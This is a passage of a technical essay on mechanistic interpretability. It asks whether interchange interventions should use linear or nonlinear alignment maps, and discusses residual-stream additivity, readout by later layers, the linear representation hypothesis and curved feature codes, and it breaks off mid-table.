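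Muon, a newer training algorithm, has no preferred basis, so if Adam causes the outliers, models trained with Muon should have fewer of them. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about the same on the other two.

The premise that the residual stream's neurons have no special status is true of the architecture but only partly true of trained models. This might justify trying neuron-aligned maps first, but it isn't an argument against rotations, because orthogonal maps include the neuron-aligned ones. Large values in a coordinate also don't show that it encodes a variable, and Sutter and colleagues describe most of the evidence for neuron-aligned encoding as indirect.

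A direction can also be special relative to the model's weights. In a 2026 forum post, Guda starts from the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict, and sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across prompts. Scrambling the most variable part throughout generation changed the first token for 64% of prompts, while scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace left about the first 23 tokens unchanged on average. If we rotate the stream and the weights together, these directions rotate too, so they are consistent with the symmetry argument.

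### Networks without a plain sum

Neither argument applies to the hidden layers of the equality network, because they have no running sum to trace and only half of the symmetry holds. If $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, where ReLU sets negative entries to zero, the next weight matrix can absorb a rotation of $h$, as *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically. But no change to $W_1$ can make the layer produce the rotated state in general, because that state can have negative entries and a ReLU's output cannot. A plain recurrent network has the same problem, since it overwrites its state through a nonlinear function at every step.

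Researchers apply DAS to networks with and without an additive residual stream. The comparison in which rotations did better than groups of neurons used the equality network, which has no such stream, so neither the stream nor its symmetry can explain that result.

Some recent transformers no longer use a plain sum either. With Attention Residuals, the input to layer $l$ is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula:

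$$a_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{l,i} v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $v_0$ is the embedding, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax over the normalised outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses a version of this method. A projection still distributes over the sum within one run. But the weights can differ between the base and the source, so the difference that a swap transfers comes partly from the layer outputs and partly from their weights.

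The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widen the stream instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four parallel streams. Before adding each block's output, the model mixes the streams with weights that depend on the token. Removing this mixing in the first half of the network raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 41%, but replacing the token-dependent weights there with their averages raised it by only 0.2%. Mixing with constant weights is a linear operation, so tracing works almost as before, although the weights for reading and writing also vary with the token. The four streams hold different vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after the first layer, so swapping a subspace in only one of them may leave copies of the variable in the other three.

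## The argument from linear readout by later layers

Another argument for linear maps starts from how a transformer reads from the residual stream, whereas additivity describes how it writes to it. Every attention head, every MLP neuron and the unembedding first multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix, which suggests the following argument.

1. A component can respond only to what its matrix passes on.
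2. So a variable that the network uses must lie in a subspace that some component reads.
3. Therefore a linear alignment map can isolate every variable that the network uses.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make a version of this argument. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out through its input weights. They say a network couldn't do this "in a single step" if the feature were encoded nonlinearly. They accept that several layers together could retrieve the feature, but their intuition is that this would generally be inefficient.

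Step 1 is almost exactly true. Step 2 is true but rules out very little. Step 3 doesn't follow, because two variables can share a subspace that a component reads, and the nonlinear operation after the matrix can separate them.

### What a read matrix ignores

The row space of a read matrix $R$ contains all combinations of its rows, and its null space contains all the vectors that it sends to zero. These two subspaces are at right angles, and any state is the sum of one part from each:

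$$h = h_{\text{row}} + h_{\text{null}}, \qquad Rh = Rh_{\text{row}}$$

For a neuron with input weights (1, 1, 0), the row space is the line spanned by (1, 1, 0). The states (2, 1, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 7) all give this neuron the input 3, because they differ only by vectors in the null space of the weights.

In a network without residual connections, such as the equality network, any component of the activation that the next layer's matrix maps to zero is lost to every later layer. In a transformer, that component stays in the residual stream, so a head many layers later can still read the 7 in (2, 1, 7). A direction is therefore unused only if it lies in the null space of every later read matrix.

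Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a swap along a direction can change the output only if the two runs differ along that direction and some later component reads it. They illustrate the second condition with the hidden layer of an MLP, which affects the rest of the model only through $W_{\text{out}}$. If $W_{\text{out}}v = 0$, swapping along $v$ leaves the MLP's output unchanged. In the smallest GPT-2, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual stream dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect. These directions can also make DAS find variables that the network doesn't use, which a later section covers.

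In the stream itself, however, later components can usually read almost every direction. A head in the same model reads at most 64 dimensions through each of its three matrices, so at least 576 dimensions have no effect on it. But the input matrix of an MLP has 3,072 rows, which normally span the whole stream, so the next MLP can read everything except the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which layer normalisation removes. Requiring a variable to lie in a subspace that some component reads therefore hardly restricts the alignment map.

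Normalisation also makes step 1 slightly inexact. Suppose a neuron reads only the first coordinate of a three-dimensional stream with RMS normalisation. For the state (3, 4, 0), it receives 1.04. If we change the third coordinate to 12, it receives 0.40, even though its weight on that coordinate is zero, because normalisation divides the larger state by a larger number. In a stream with hundreds of dimensions, swapping a few of them usually has a much smaller effect.

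### When the argument works

Suppose the later layers receive $Y_1$ only through the number $w_1 \cdot h$ and $Y_2$ only through $w_2 \cdot h$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ aren't parallel. We can then build an invertible matrix whose first two rows are $w_1$ and $w_2$. If we multiply $h$ by this matrix and replace the first coordinate of the result with the source's, $w_1 \cdot h$ takes the source's value and $w_2 \cdot h$ stays the same. If the remaining rows can hold everything else that the later layers read, this matrix is the linear alignment map we wanted, although it need not be orthogonal.

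The MLP from the previous section stores $Y_1$ as the length of its output and $Y_2$ as the direction. Whether a linear map works for it depends on how later layers read that output. No linear map worked before because the later layers responded correctly only to the four vectors the MLP writes, (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Suppose instead that one later neuron detects the length by firing when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.5$, and another detects the direction by firing when $h_1 - h_2 > 0$. Then the map to the coordinates $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$ works. Swapping the length from (0, 2) into (1, 0) gives a sum of 2 and a difference of 1, which is the state (1.5, 0.5). The MLP never writes this vector, but both neurons respond to it correctly.

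Linear readout supports linear maps when each variable has its own read directions. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so the argument needs it as an extra premise.

### Two bits in one coordinate

Suppose a network stores two bits, $A$ and $B$, in a single coordinate as $x = 2A + B$. Two ReLU units in the next layer can recover $A$:

| $x$ | $A$ | $B$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | Difference |
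|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The difference equals $A$, and $B = x - 2A$. A transformer keeps $x$ in the residual stream, so after one ordinary MLP, later components can read $A$ from the MLP's output and $B$ by subtracting twice that output from $x$.

No linear subspace separates $A$ and $B$, though. The state has one coordinate, so a linear swap copies all of $x$ or none of it. If the base is $x = 1$ and the source is $x = 2$, swapping only $A$ should give $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, which is $x = 3$. Copying gives 2 and not copying gives 1. Each choice produces the right state for eight of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source.

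The linear map still fails if we add a coordinate $s$ that is always 0 and that the later layers ignore. The base and the source differ only in $x$, so the matrix $P$ always moves $x$ by a fixed multiple $p$ of the difference. Swapping $A$ from $x = 1$ into $x = 0$ should change nothing, which requires $p = 0$, but swapping it from $x = 2$ into $x = 0$ should give 2, which requires $p = 1$.

A nonlinear map can use the spare coordinate. Writing $A(x)$ for the difference of the two ReLU units, it takes two steps:

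$$s' = s + A(x), \qquad x' = x - 2s'$$

Now $s'$ is $A$ and $x'$ is $B$. The map is invertible because we can undo the steps in reverse order, with $x = x' + 2s'$ and then $s = s' - A(x)$. The base becomes $(x', s') = (1, 0)$ and the source becomes $(0, 1)$. Taking $s'$ from the source gives $(1, 1)$, which maps back to $x = 3$ and $s = 0$, as required.

The nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained are reversible networks, built from steps like these, each of which updates one part of the state using a function of the other part. This step needs only two hidden units, while the nonlinear maps that fit untrained networks were far larger. The objection that a nonlinear map performs the computation itself is therefore much weaker here.

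In the example, $A$ is linearly decodable, because a linear probe with a threshold at 1.5 classifies it without error, but no linear swap can change $A$ without disturbing $B$. $B$ is not linearly decodable, because a single threshold classifies at most three of the four values correctly.

Elhage and colleagues describe a version for two real numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, which they pack into one number:

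$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a way to store two numbers in one, by rounding $x$ down to a multiple of $1/Z$ and adding $y/Z$. With $Z = 10$, the pair (0.73, 0.4) becomes 0.74, where the first digit stores $x$ roughly and the rest stores $y$. Rounding down is discontinuous, so a network would have to approximate the jumps with steep linear segments. Even with $Z = 3$ and segments 0.1 wide, the approximation had a lower squared error on uniformly random values than keeping one number or storing the average. The paper nevertheless considers it unlikely that large models use such schemes pervasively.

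### Linear storage without linear access

The code $x = 2A + B$ is linear in the sense that *Toy Models of Superposition* uses, since it's a sum of feature values multiplied by fixed vectors (here the numbers 2 and 1). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this property linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear probe can recover each feature's value. The two-bit code has linear representation but not linear accessibility.

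They prove that a state needs more width to store its features if the decoder has to be linear. Suppose a state stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. A width proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough if any decoder is allowed, but the width must grow almost as fast as $k^2$ if the decoder is linear. A network that decodes nonlinearly could therefore tolerate many more active features in the same width, which is a reason to expect some pressure away from linear access. But the decoder in the classical $k \log(m/k)$ result solves an optimisation problem for every state, and one transformer layer may not be able to do anything comparable.

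Garg and colleagues also show that a single neuron has almost no advantage over a linear probe. An activation function such as ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, so if a neuron's output separates the cases where a binary feature is present from those where it's absent, a threshold on the neuron's input does too. Their lower bound therefore still holds after adding a bias and such an activation function. This supports the original argument for individual neurons, but recovering $A$ exactly from $x$ took two neurons, and Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open problem.

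*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover its value within a set tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. For the two-bit code, with all four values equally common, the best linear estimate explains 80% of the variance in $A$ and 20% of the variance in $B$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value that precisely. A poor linear estimate is therefore weak evidence that the network needs a nonlinear reader, since a rough indication of whether the feature is present may be enough.

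### Groups of neurons and attention heads

Each neuron reads one direction, but a layer contains many neurons, and several may read the same plane from different angles. Four of them can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2) = |h_1| + |h_2|$$

which measures how far the state is from the origin. No direction in the plane holds this quantity, yet the next layer can act on it. With enough neurons, a layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded part of the plane. As with the ring in the first section, a linear map can still give the whole plane to one variable, and features on circles may need no more than that. The linear map fails if the network uses the distance and the angle as separate variables.

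Attention scores are nonlinear in another way. Before the softmax, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(W_Q n_i)\cdot(W_K n_j) = n_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, n_j$$

which is a product of two linear reads. Suppose each position stores a bit as +1 or −1 and the head reads that bit on both sides. The score is +1 if the bits match and −1 if they don't. The head can act on the match even though neither position stores it. If an experimenter swaps only the state at position $j$ and leaves position $i$ alone, the score is linear in what changes. If the swap affects both sides, as it does when a head attends to its own position, the score is quadratic.

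Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared linear probes with probes that add one product of two linear reads. On a task about whether two tokens agree, the product probes' AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher across several sizes of Pythia. We'd expect this if agreement is available as a product and not along a direction. But these are trained probes, so the result shows what a head could extract, not what Pythia's own heads do.

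Lee and Kondor's theory concerns the last layer, where the case for linearity looks strongest because only the unembedding still acts on the state. They prove that if two models give identical scores on every input, and the states and the readout matrix both span the full width, then the models' final states are related by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the readout has a bias. They argue that a good family of probes should therefore be closed under such changes of coordinates. Linear probes with a constant term meet this condition, but so do polynomials of degree at most 2, or at most 3. Lee and Kondor also prove that, among families whose probes are linear combinations of a fixed finite set of functions, only polynomials up to some degree qualify. The symmetry at the last layer therefore permits linear probes but gives no reason to exclude polynomials of higher degree.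 The theorem covers only probes, and an invertible alignment map has to meet further conditions.

### Matching the map to the reader

The debate over how expressive probes should be bears directly on this argument. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reviews both sides. One side holds that the accuracy of a simple probe may better reflect what the representation contains, and the other that an expressive probe can find information in any form the model might use. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that, to measure how much information a component could extract from a representation, the probe should have the same architecture as that component.

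They tested this with a probe in the form of an attention head, training new query and key matrices to predict a sentence's syntax tree from a language model's states. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, each at its best layer, and much less from an untrained model. Earlier probes had in effect forced the query and key matrices to be equal. With that restriction, the best result in English was only about 23 bits, so a probe weaker than an attention head underestimated how much syntactic information the head could use.

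The principle contains the case for linear probes as a special case. If the reader is a final layer that consists of a matrix and a softmax, a probe with the same architecture is a linear probe. For other readers it permits more. If we extend it from probes to alignment maps, which Pimentel and colleagues didn't do, we get something like this:

| Reader | What it computes from the state | Maps it would justify |
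|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | linear scores | linear |
| One MLP neuron | a threshold or ramp along one direction | linear |
| Attention scores | products of two linear reads | linear, plus pairwise products |
| A whole MLP layer | sums of many ramps | nonlinear, one hidden layer |
| All later layers | whatever the rest of the network can compute | nonlinear, many layers |

A single MLP layer can compute the map that separates two bits stored in one coordinate. So if we accept that a representation is whatever later layers can use, the readout argument justifies some nonlinear maps as well as linear ones.

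Pimentel and colleagues say that their probe measures what a component could use. When they used the attention weights of BERT's own heads instead of training new ones, no head produced a close match to a syntax tree, though several heads may each use part of the tree. The same caution still applies to alignment maps. We can use a component's architecture to decide which maps are reasonable to try, but its trained weights determine which variables it actually reads.

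### Where representation ends and computation begins

A defender of linear maps can reply that the two ReLU units are part of the next MLP. On this view, the stream holds one variable, $x$, with four possible values, and $A$ and $B$ become separate variables only after the MLP computes $A$ from $x$. A linear map should therefore fail to find them before the MLP. It will find them one layer later, because $A$ then has its own direction and $B$ is a linear combination of that direction and $x$.

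Elhage and colleagues take a similar position on their packing scheme. They say we could treat the packed coordinate as an ordinary linear direction and reverse engineer the packing and unpacking like any other circuit. They make an exception for networks that do complex computation directly in a complicated nonlinear code, but they consider such networks unlikely.

An advantage of this reply is that it draws a line between representation and computation. We need some such line to say in which layer a variable appears. Different prompts almost surely have different hidden states, so if we counted everything a powerful enough reader could compute from a hidden state as already represented there, the first layer would represent the answer to every question about the prompt.

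But the reply doesn't show that the line belongs just after the matrix multiplication. Multiplying by a matrix is also computation, and Elhage and colleagues note that linear functions account for the vast majority of a network's arithmetic. A defender might say that the matrix shouldn't count because every component applies one, but every MLP neuron also applies its activation function in the same step. Sutter and colleagues add that, since networks compute nonlinear functions, there is no prior reason for them to encode information linearly.

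Swaps can't settle the matter either. Suppose the next MLP never computes $A$ at all, and instead computes whether the two bits differ, directly from $x$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

This gives 0, 1, 1, 0 for the four values of $x$. The network seems to use a single four-valued variable, but the nonlinear map passes every test for $A$ and $B$, because each swap produces a value of $x$ that occurs on some real input and the network answers correctly on real inputs. The tests would also succeed for this reason if each bit had its own coordinate, so a perfect IIA wouldn't show in either case that the later layers treat the bits separately. An experimenter would have to look at the reader's weights to find that out.

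The limits of the component that reads a state can also count against a nonlinear map, such as the recoding of the four-bit circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard. The only component that reads the recoded variables copies the final answer to the output, so a map no more powerful than that component couldn't do the recoding. Here the architectural bottleneck principle gives the same result as the linear restriction. The two give different results on the two-bit code if the next layer is an MLP. I think the principle is right in both cases, because its result depends on what the network can do with the state.

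It is hard to decide what counts as the reader. If it is the next MLP, the principle allows maps with one hidden layer. If it is everything that follows, the principle allows far more complex maps. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested has 24 layers, and they made their swaps in the middle, so a map could be as complex as twelve transformer layers. The eight-layer reversible network that aligned the algorithm with an untrained model had only 64 hidden units per layer, so it would probably fall within that limit. Using the rest of the network as the standard therefore brings back the trivial alignments that a restriction was meant to prevent, while using a single component requires the experimenter to know in advance which component reads the variable.

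## The linear representation hypothesis as a premise

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps when they have separate reasons to think that a network encodes the relevant features linearly. Researchers most often cite the linear representation hypothesis as the reason. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025. They list 38 papers that rely on the hypothesis to justify linear tools, 11 that report supporting examples and 6 that report counterexamples.

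The linear representation hypothesis may not be enough to justify restricting alignment maps to linear subspaces. If a variable sits in a linear subspace, a linear map can isolate it. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that place features in different kinds of mathematical object. Most of these claims leave open whether other variables use the same subspace, and a swap depends on that.

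### A feature lies in a subspace

The weakest version of the linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each feature in some linear subspace. On its own, this is trivially true, because the whole space is a subspace of itself. In a layer with 768 neurons, for example, every feature lies in a 768-dimensional subspace, however the network encodes it.

An alignment of that size can even pass its tests. If we give a variable all the coordinates of a layer, $P$ is the identity matrix and the swap replaces the whole state, so $h' = h_s$. If the network is feed-forward and the algorithm's only variable is the final answer, the network then gives the source's answer, as the algorithm predicts. Every feed-forward network that solves the task therefore passes.

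The claim has content if the subspace is small or if no other variable uses it, and either condition can hold without the other. In the first layer of the equality network, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ each took 8 of the 16 dimensions, so neither subspace was small, but DAS separated the variables perfectly. The MLP that stores $Y_1$ as the length of its output and $Y_2$ as the direction needs only two dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands, but a linear map may be unable to separate the two variables. So an alignment map needs a subspace that the other variables don't use. Requiring the subspace to be small mainly makes it harder for an alignment to succeed for uninteresting reasons.

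### A feature is a direction

*Toy Models of Superposition* popularised a much stronger version, in which each feature corresponds to one direction. If a variable corresponds to one direction that no other variable shares, a swap with $k = 1$ is enough.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith thinks considerable evidence supports the weak form and calls the strong form much more speculative.

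This matters for a researcher who wants to find $Y_1$ in a particular network. Under the weak form, $Y_1$ may or may not be one of the linear features. The strong form makes it likely that $Y_1$ is linear, but if it allows exceptions, $Y_1$ could be one of them. Only the claim that all features are directions would guarantee this, and a single clear exception refutes that claim.

Smith also doubts that a system needs an explicit representation of everything it acts on. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through the possible continuations scored it higher. The system may then have no internal representation of the reasons for its preference, in which case no alignment map, linear or not, could find a variable for them. So the strong form of the hypothesis could fail without this being evidence for nonlinear maps.

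### Strength as length, combination as addition

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, later decided that its definition of linear representation conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. In a note edited by Adam Jermyn for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah says the second claim is the one that matters.

- Composition as addition: the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
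- Intensity as scaling: a feature becomes stronger as its vector gets longer, without changing direction.

A feature with several dimensions can satisfy both. Olah thinks that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that a failure of linearity itself would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

Linear alignment maps require the representations of different variables to add, but they don't require each one to scale with its variable's value, because a swap works however a variable's values are arranged inside its subspace. If the hidden state is a sum with one term per variable, and the terms lie in linearly independent subspaces, some invertible linear map gives each variable its own coordinates.

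Addition isn't enough if the directions aren't independent. The code $x = 2A + B$ from the previous section adds one term for each bit, but both terms lie on the same line, so no linear swap changes $A$ alone. Olah's note avoids this by requiring features to be orthogonal or almost orthogonal, which he describes as sufficient for addition to work but not strictly necessary.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

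Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses of "linear representation".

- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, all differ along the same direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe gives the probability of the concept's value.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

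They connect these senses at the model's last layer, where the state $\lambda$ and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word give the probabilities. For any two words,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

This is linear in $\lambda$ by construction. The substantive claim is that the difference between queen and king points in the same direction as the difference between woman and man. If it does, one direction $\gamma_W$ measures the concept $W$ for every pair of words. To change the concept, we need a vector $\lambda_W$ with $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_W > 0$ and $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z = 0$ for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$.

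The vector that measures a concept can differ from the vector that changes it without affecting other concepts. Suppose the model measures the gender of the next word along (1, 0) and its language along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the state raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged. Park and colleagues define a different inner product, the causal inner product, under which the two vectors coincide.

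An interchange intervention with $k = 1$ needs both vectors, because its matrix has the form

$$P = v\,w^\top, \qquad w \cdot v = 1$$

It measures how far the source differs from the base along $w$, then moves the base that far along $v$. In the example, $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. If the base is (0, 2) and the source is (3, 1), they differ by 3 along $w$, so the new state is (3, −1). Its gender reading is 3, like the source's, and its language reading is 2, like the base's.

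The measurement sense alone doesn't justify a linear alignment map, since a probe can read a variable that no linear swap can change. The intervention sense gives a direction in which to move each base state, but no way to work out how far.

The theorems cover only binary concepts whose value we can determine from the next word, and only at the last layer, but researchers usually apply DAS in earlier layers.

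### Evidence for linear features

The hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for king minus the vector for queen is close to man minus woman. Analogy tests seemed to confirm the pattern, but the results depended on the test. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe word vectors reached a reported 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger set with more kinds of relation.

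Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained linear probes on a transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes that classified each stone as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that classified each stone as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is, so a linear probe for colour has to combine the two. In causal abstraction, a linear map can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variables, even if the network represents closely related ones linearly.

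A probe shows only that information is available in a state. Lee and colleagues separate whether a linear representation forms from whether the network uses it, and only interventions address the second question. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild hidden states as sums of a few learned directions. Strengthening that direction steered the model towards text about the bridge.

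Andy Arditi and colleagues did something similar with refusal. They took the difference between two average activations, and either added it to the hidden states or projected its direction out of them. Both changed the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues point out that the two operations test different claims, because the effect of adding a vector depends on its length and the effect of projecting it out doesn't. Projection is closer to DAS, because it measures and changes the state along the same line. However, neither operation is a swap, and changing a behaviour by moving along a direction doesn't show that every other variable stayed the same.

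The theory that predicts linear structure covers the last layer, but experiments usually find that structure most clearly in the middle layers. For example, Lee and colleagues describe tests of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. The reported nonlinear cases were most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues treat this mismatch as an open problem. The experimental evidence does come from the layers where researchers use DAS, but the theorems don't explain it.

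### Why training might produce linear structure

Yibo Jiang and colleagues argue that training a network to predict the next word with a softmax and cross-entropy loss promotes linear structure in the last layer. Another explanation for linear structure is that networks tend to learn representations from which later layers can retrieve information with little computation, although Lee and colleagues consider this largely speculative.

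Whether a model encodes a relation linearly may also depend on its training data. Jack Merullo and colleagues fitted a linear map from the hidden state of a subject, such as a country, to that of a related object, such as its capital. This worked for pairs that often occur together in the training data and failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well, so a model can learn a relation without encoding it in this linear form. The link with how often pairs occur together is a correlation, and a linear relation between two states isn't quite the same as a variable with its own subspace.

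*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews two further results. The first is that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pre-training. The second is that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same output distribution or in none of them. The second result is consistent with the theorem by Lee and Kondor, since an invertible linear map between two models' final states preserves linear structure. Under those conditions, linearity in the last layer depends on the model's output distribution and not on the particular training run, but the result doesn't establish which properties are linear.

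### Curved codes and the dimension they need

Most of the reported counterexamples are features that aren't single directions. They refute the claim that every feature is a direction, but not the claim that the vast majority are. A linear map may still isolate these features with a larger $k$.

In the best-known case, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and use these circles for modular arithmetic, such as working out which day comes a given number of days after another. Moving the hidden state along the circle changed the output predictably.

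Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday, two sevenths of the way round the circle, is at (−0.22, 0.97). Replacing Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's gives (−0.22, 0), which is close to the centre and doesn't correspond to any day. Replacing both coordinates gives Wednesday, so $k = 1$ fails and $k = 2$ works.

However, if scaling represents intensity, as Olah suggests, the angle would encode the day and the distance from the centre would encode how strongly the feature is present. If the algorithm has separate variables for the day and the feature's strength, they share the plane in the same way as the length and direction of the MLP's output, and no linear map separates them.

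Numbers raise a similar issue. Lee and colleagues report that Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a spiral code for the numbers in two-digit addition, in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple spiral places the number $n$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ n\right)$$

If the algorithm's variable is the whole number, $k = 3$ isolates it. But suppose the algorithm has separate variables for the ones digit and the tens digit. The numbers 10 and 20 have the same ones digit and differ only in the third coordinate, so a swap of the ones digit must ignore differences in that coordinate. It then has to work out the change in the third coordinate from the movement around the circle alone:

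- Going from digit 0 to 5 moves the point on the circle by (−2, 0), and has to raise the third coordinate by 5.
- Going from digit 1 to 4 moves it by (−1.62, 0), and has to raise the third coordinate by 3.

The first needs a rise of 2.5 per unit of movement and the second needs 1.85, so no fixed matrix can do both. A network that stored each digit on its own circle, in separate dimensions, wouldn't have this problem, because $k = 2$ would isolate each digit.

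### The curved feature sets of 2026

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for many more concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved the state gradually from one concept's average position to another's, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, the probabilities of the output words changed smoothly.

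They propose a model in which the hidden state is a sum of points from several curved sets, each inside its own low-dimensional subspace, possibly shifted by a constant. Features that are single directions are a special case. They don't claim that real networks satisfy the model. If a network did, and the subspaces were linearly independent, a linear map could isolate each set however curved it was. The constant shifts would cancel in the difference between the base and the source.

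Colours show the limits of this. Bhalla and colleagues found them represented on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with dimensions for hue and lightness. In an idealised version, a colour has coordinates $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta,\ r^2)$, where the angle $\theta$ is the hue and $r$ sets the lightness. Changing $r$ from 2 to 1 moves the state by (−1, 0, −3) when $\theta = 0°$ and by (1, 0, −3) when $\theta = 180°$. To swap lightness, $P$ must preserve both changes, and therefore every vector in the plane they span. The states (−1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 4) both lie in that plane, so swapping lightness from the first into the second gives (−1, 0, 1), which transfers the hue as well. With $k = 3$, a linear map can isolate colour as one variable, but it can't separate hue from lightness.

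Other work on curved codes includes *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* by Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), which compares steering a state along a curve with steering it in a straight line. Their method for language models, described in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), fits a smooth curve through the average activation of each class and steers along it. They also tested a visual model of Mountain Car, a simple control task, and found that distances along the curve recovered the order of the car's positions, while straight-line distances scrambled it.

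The choice between a straight and a curved path matters most where the curve bends sharply. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how models represent personas, the straight path between some pairs of personas crossed regions where no observed persona lies, and the model behaved incoherently there. For other pairs, the straight and curved paths nearly coincided. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that nonlinear steering is most effective where curvature is high.

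None of this counts against linear maps in interchange interventions, because a swap puts the source's coordinates directly into the base state rather than moving the state along a path. If the subspace contains the whole curve, the result lands on the curve at the source's position.

Finding a subspace that contains the whole curve is difficult. Olah's note suggests that networks may bend a feature through more dimensions than its basic shape needs, to keep nearby values distinguishable. A circle that looks clean in two dimensions might therefore need a larger $k$, and dimensions that look like noise might be essential to it.

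### Tokens stored by magnitude

The most important counterexample for alignment maps comes from recurrent networks. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, including Geiger, studied GRUs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory. They found that GRUs can store the tokens of a sequence at different magnitudes, in concentric layers that they compared to an onion.

A simplified version with two positions shows why this defeats linear maps. Let $e(t)$ be a fixed vector for token $t$, and let the state after tokens $a$ and $b$ be

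$$h = 10\,e(a) + e(b)$$

Replacing token X with token Y changes the state by $10(e(Y) - e(X))$ if the token is in the first position and by $e(Y) - e(X)$ if it is in the second. To swap only the first token, $P$ must keep the first change and remove the second. No matrix can do this for any $k$, because both changes lie along the same direction. A nonlinear map could find the larger term, subtract it, and then read the remainder.

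In the other cases, a linear map fails only if the algorithm splits the feature into parts. Here a linear map can't separate the natural variables, which are the tokens at each position. The table below uses the idealised shapes above, and assumes that later layers respond correctly only to states that arise on real inputs.

| Feature | Code | What a linear map isolates | What it can't separate |
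|---|---|---|---|
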